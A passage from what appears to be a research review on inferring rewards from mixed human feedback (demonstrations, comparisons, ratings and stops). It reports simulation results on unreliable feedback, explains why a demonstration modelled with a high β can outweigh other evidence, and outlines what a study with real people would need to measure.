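When comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable, the program kept at least 90 per cent of its original score. A program that learned from the unreliable type alone usually did far worse. With unreliable comparisons alone, for example, the score on the sparse grid fell from 80 to 20. The other types of evidence can therefore make up for one unreliable type, unless that type is demonstrations. Unreliable demonstrations cut the score to 38 per cent of its original value on the cliff grid, 50 per cent on the sparse grid and 77 per cent on the trap grid.

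Each grid had one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. The demonstration could outweigh the other evidence because its likelihood has a factor for every step, and because the program modelled the demonstrator as a nearly perfect expert. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 less than the other. A person with β = 0.1 takes the worse action 48 per cent of the time, but under the program's β = 10 the probability is only about 1 in 22,000. A few such steps are enough to make the true reward look almost impossible. A designer who is unsure how skilled the demonstrator is could reduce this effect by assuming a lower β, as Bıyık and colleagues did.

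### What a test with people would need to measure

Metz and colleagues and Baur and colleagues both simulated feedback with models much like those they used to interpret it. Baur and colleagues generated all four types of feedback from the formulas that MAVRL assumes, and their tests of unreliable feedback changed only the amount of noise or the readiness to stop. The results therefore show how well the methods combine evidence when the models of human feedback have the right form and the observations are independent.

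People's mistakes are likely to be related across types of evidence. The Lunar Lander players who misjudged gravity might fly badly in a demonstration, give a safe descent a low rating and stop a landing that was going well, all for the same reason. MAVRL would treat these as three separate pieces of evidence, so adding more types would increase its confidence in the wrong reward. In the simulations, by contrast, a second type usually helped to correct the first.

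Researchers could have the same people give several types of feedback on one task, with fixed prizes so that the true reward is known. They could then check whether a person's errors in demonstrations predict their errors in ratings, and whether a push changes the chance of a halt. The same data would provide an estimate of β for each type of feedback. Researchers would also need to record how long each type takes, and compare a mixture with the best single type when both are given the same amount of time. They would have to test the inferred rewards in new environments too, because a policy can score well in the original environment even when the inferred reward is wrong.
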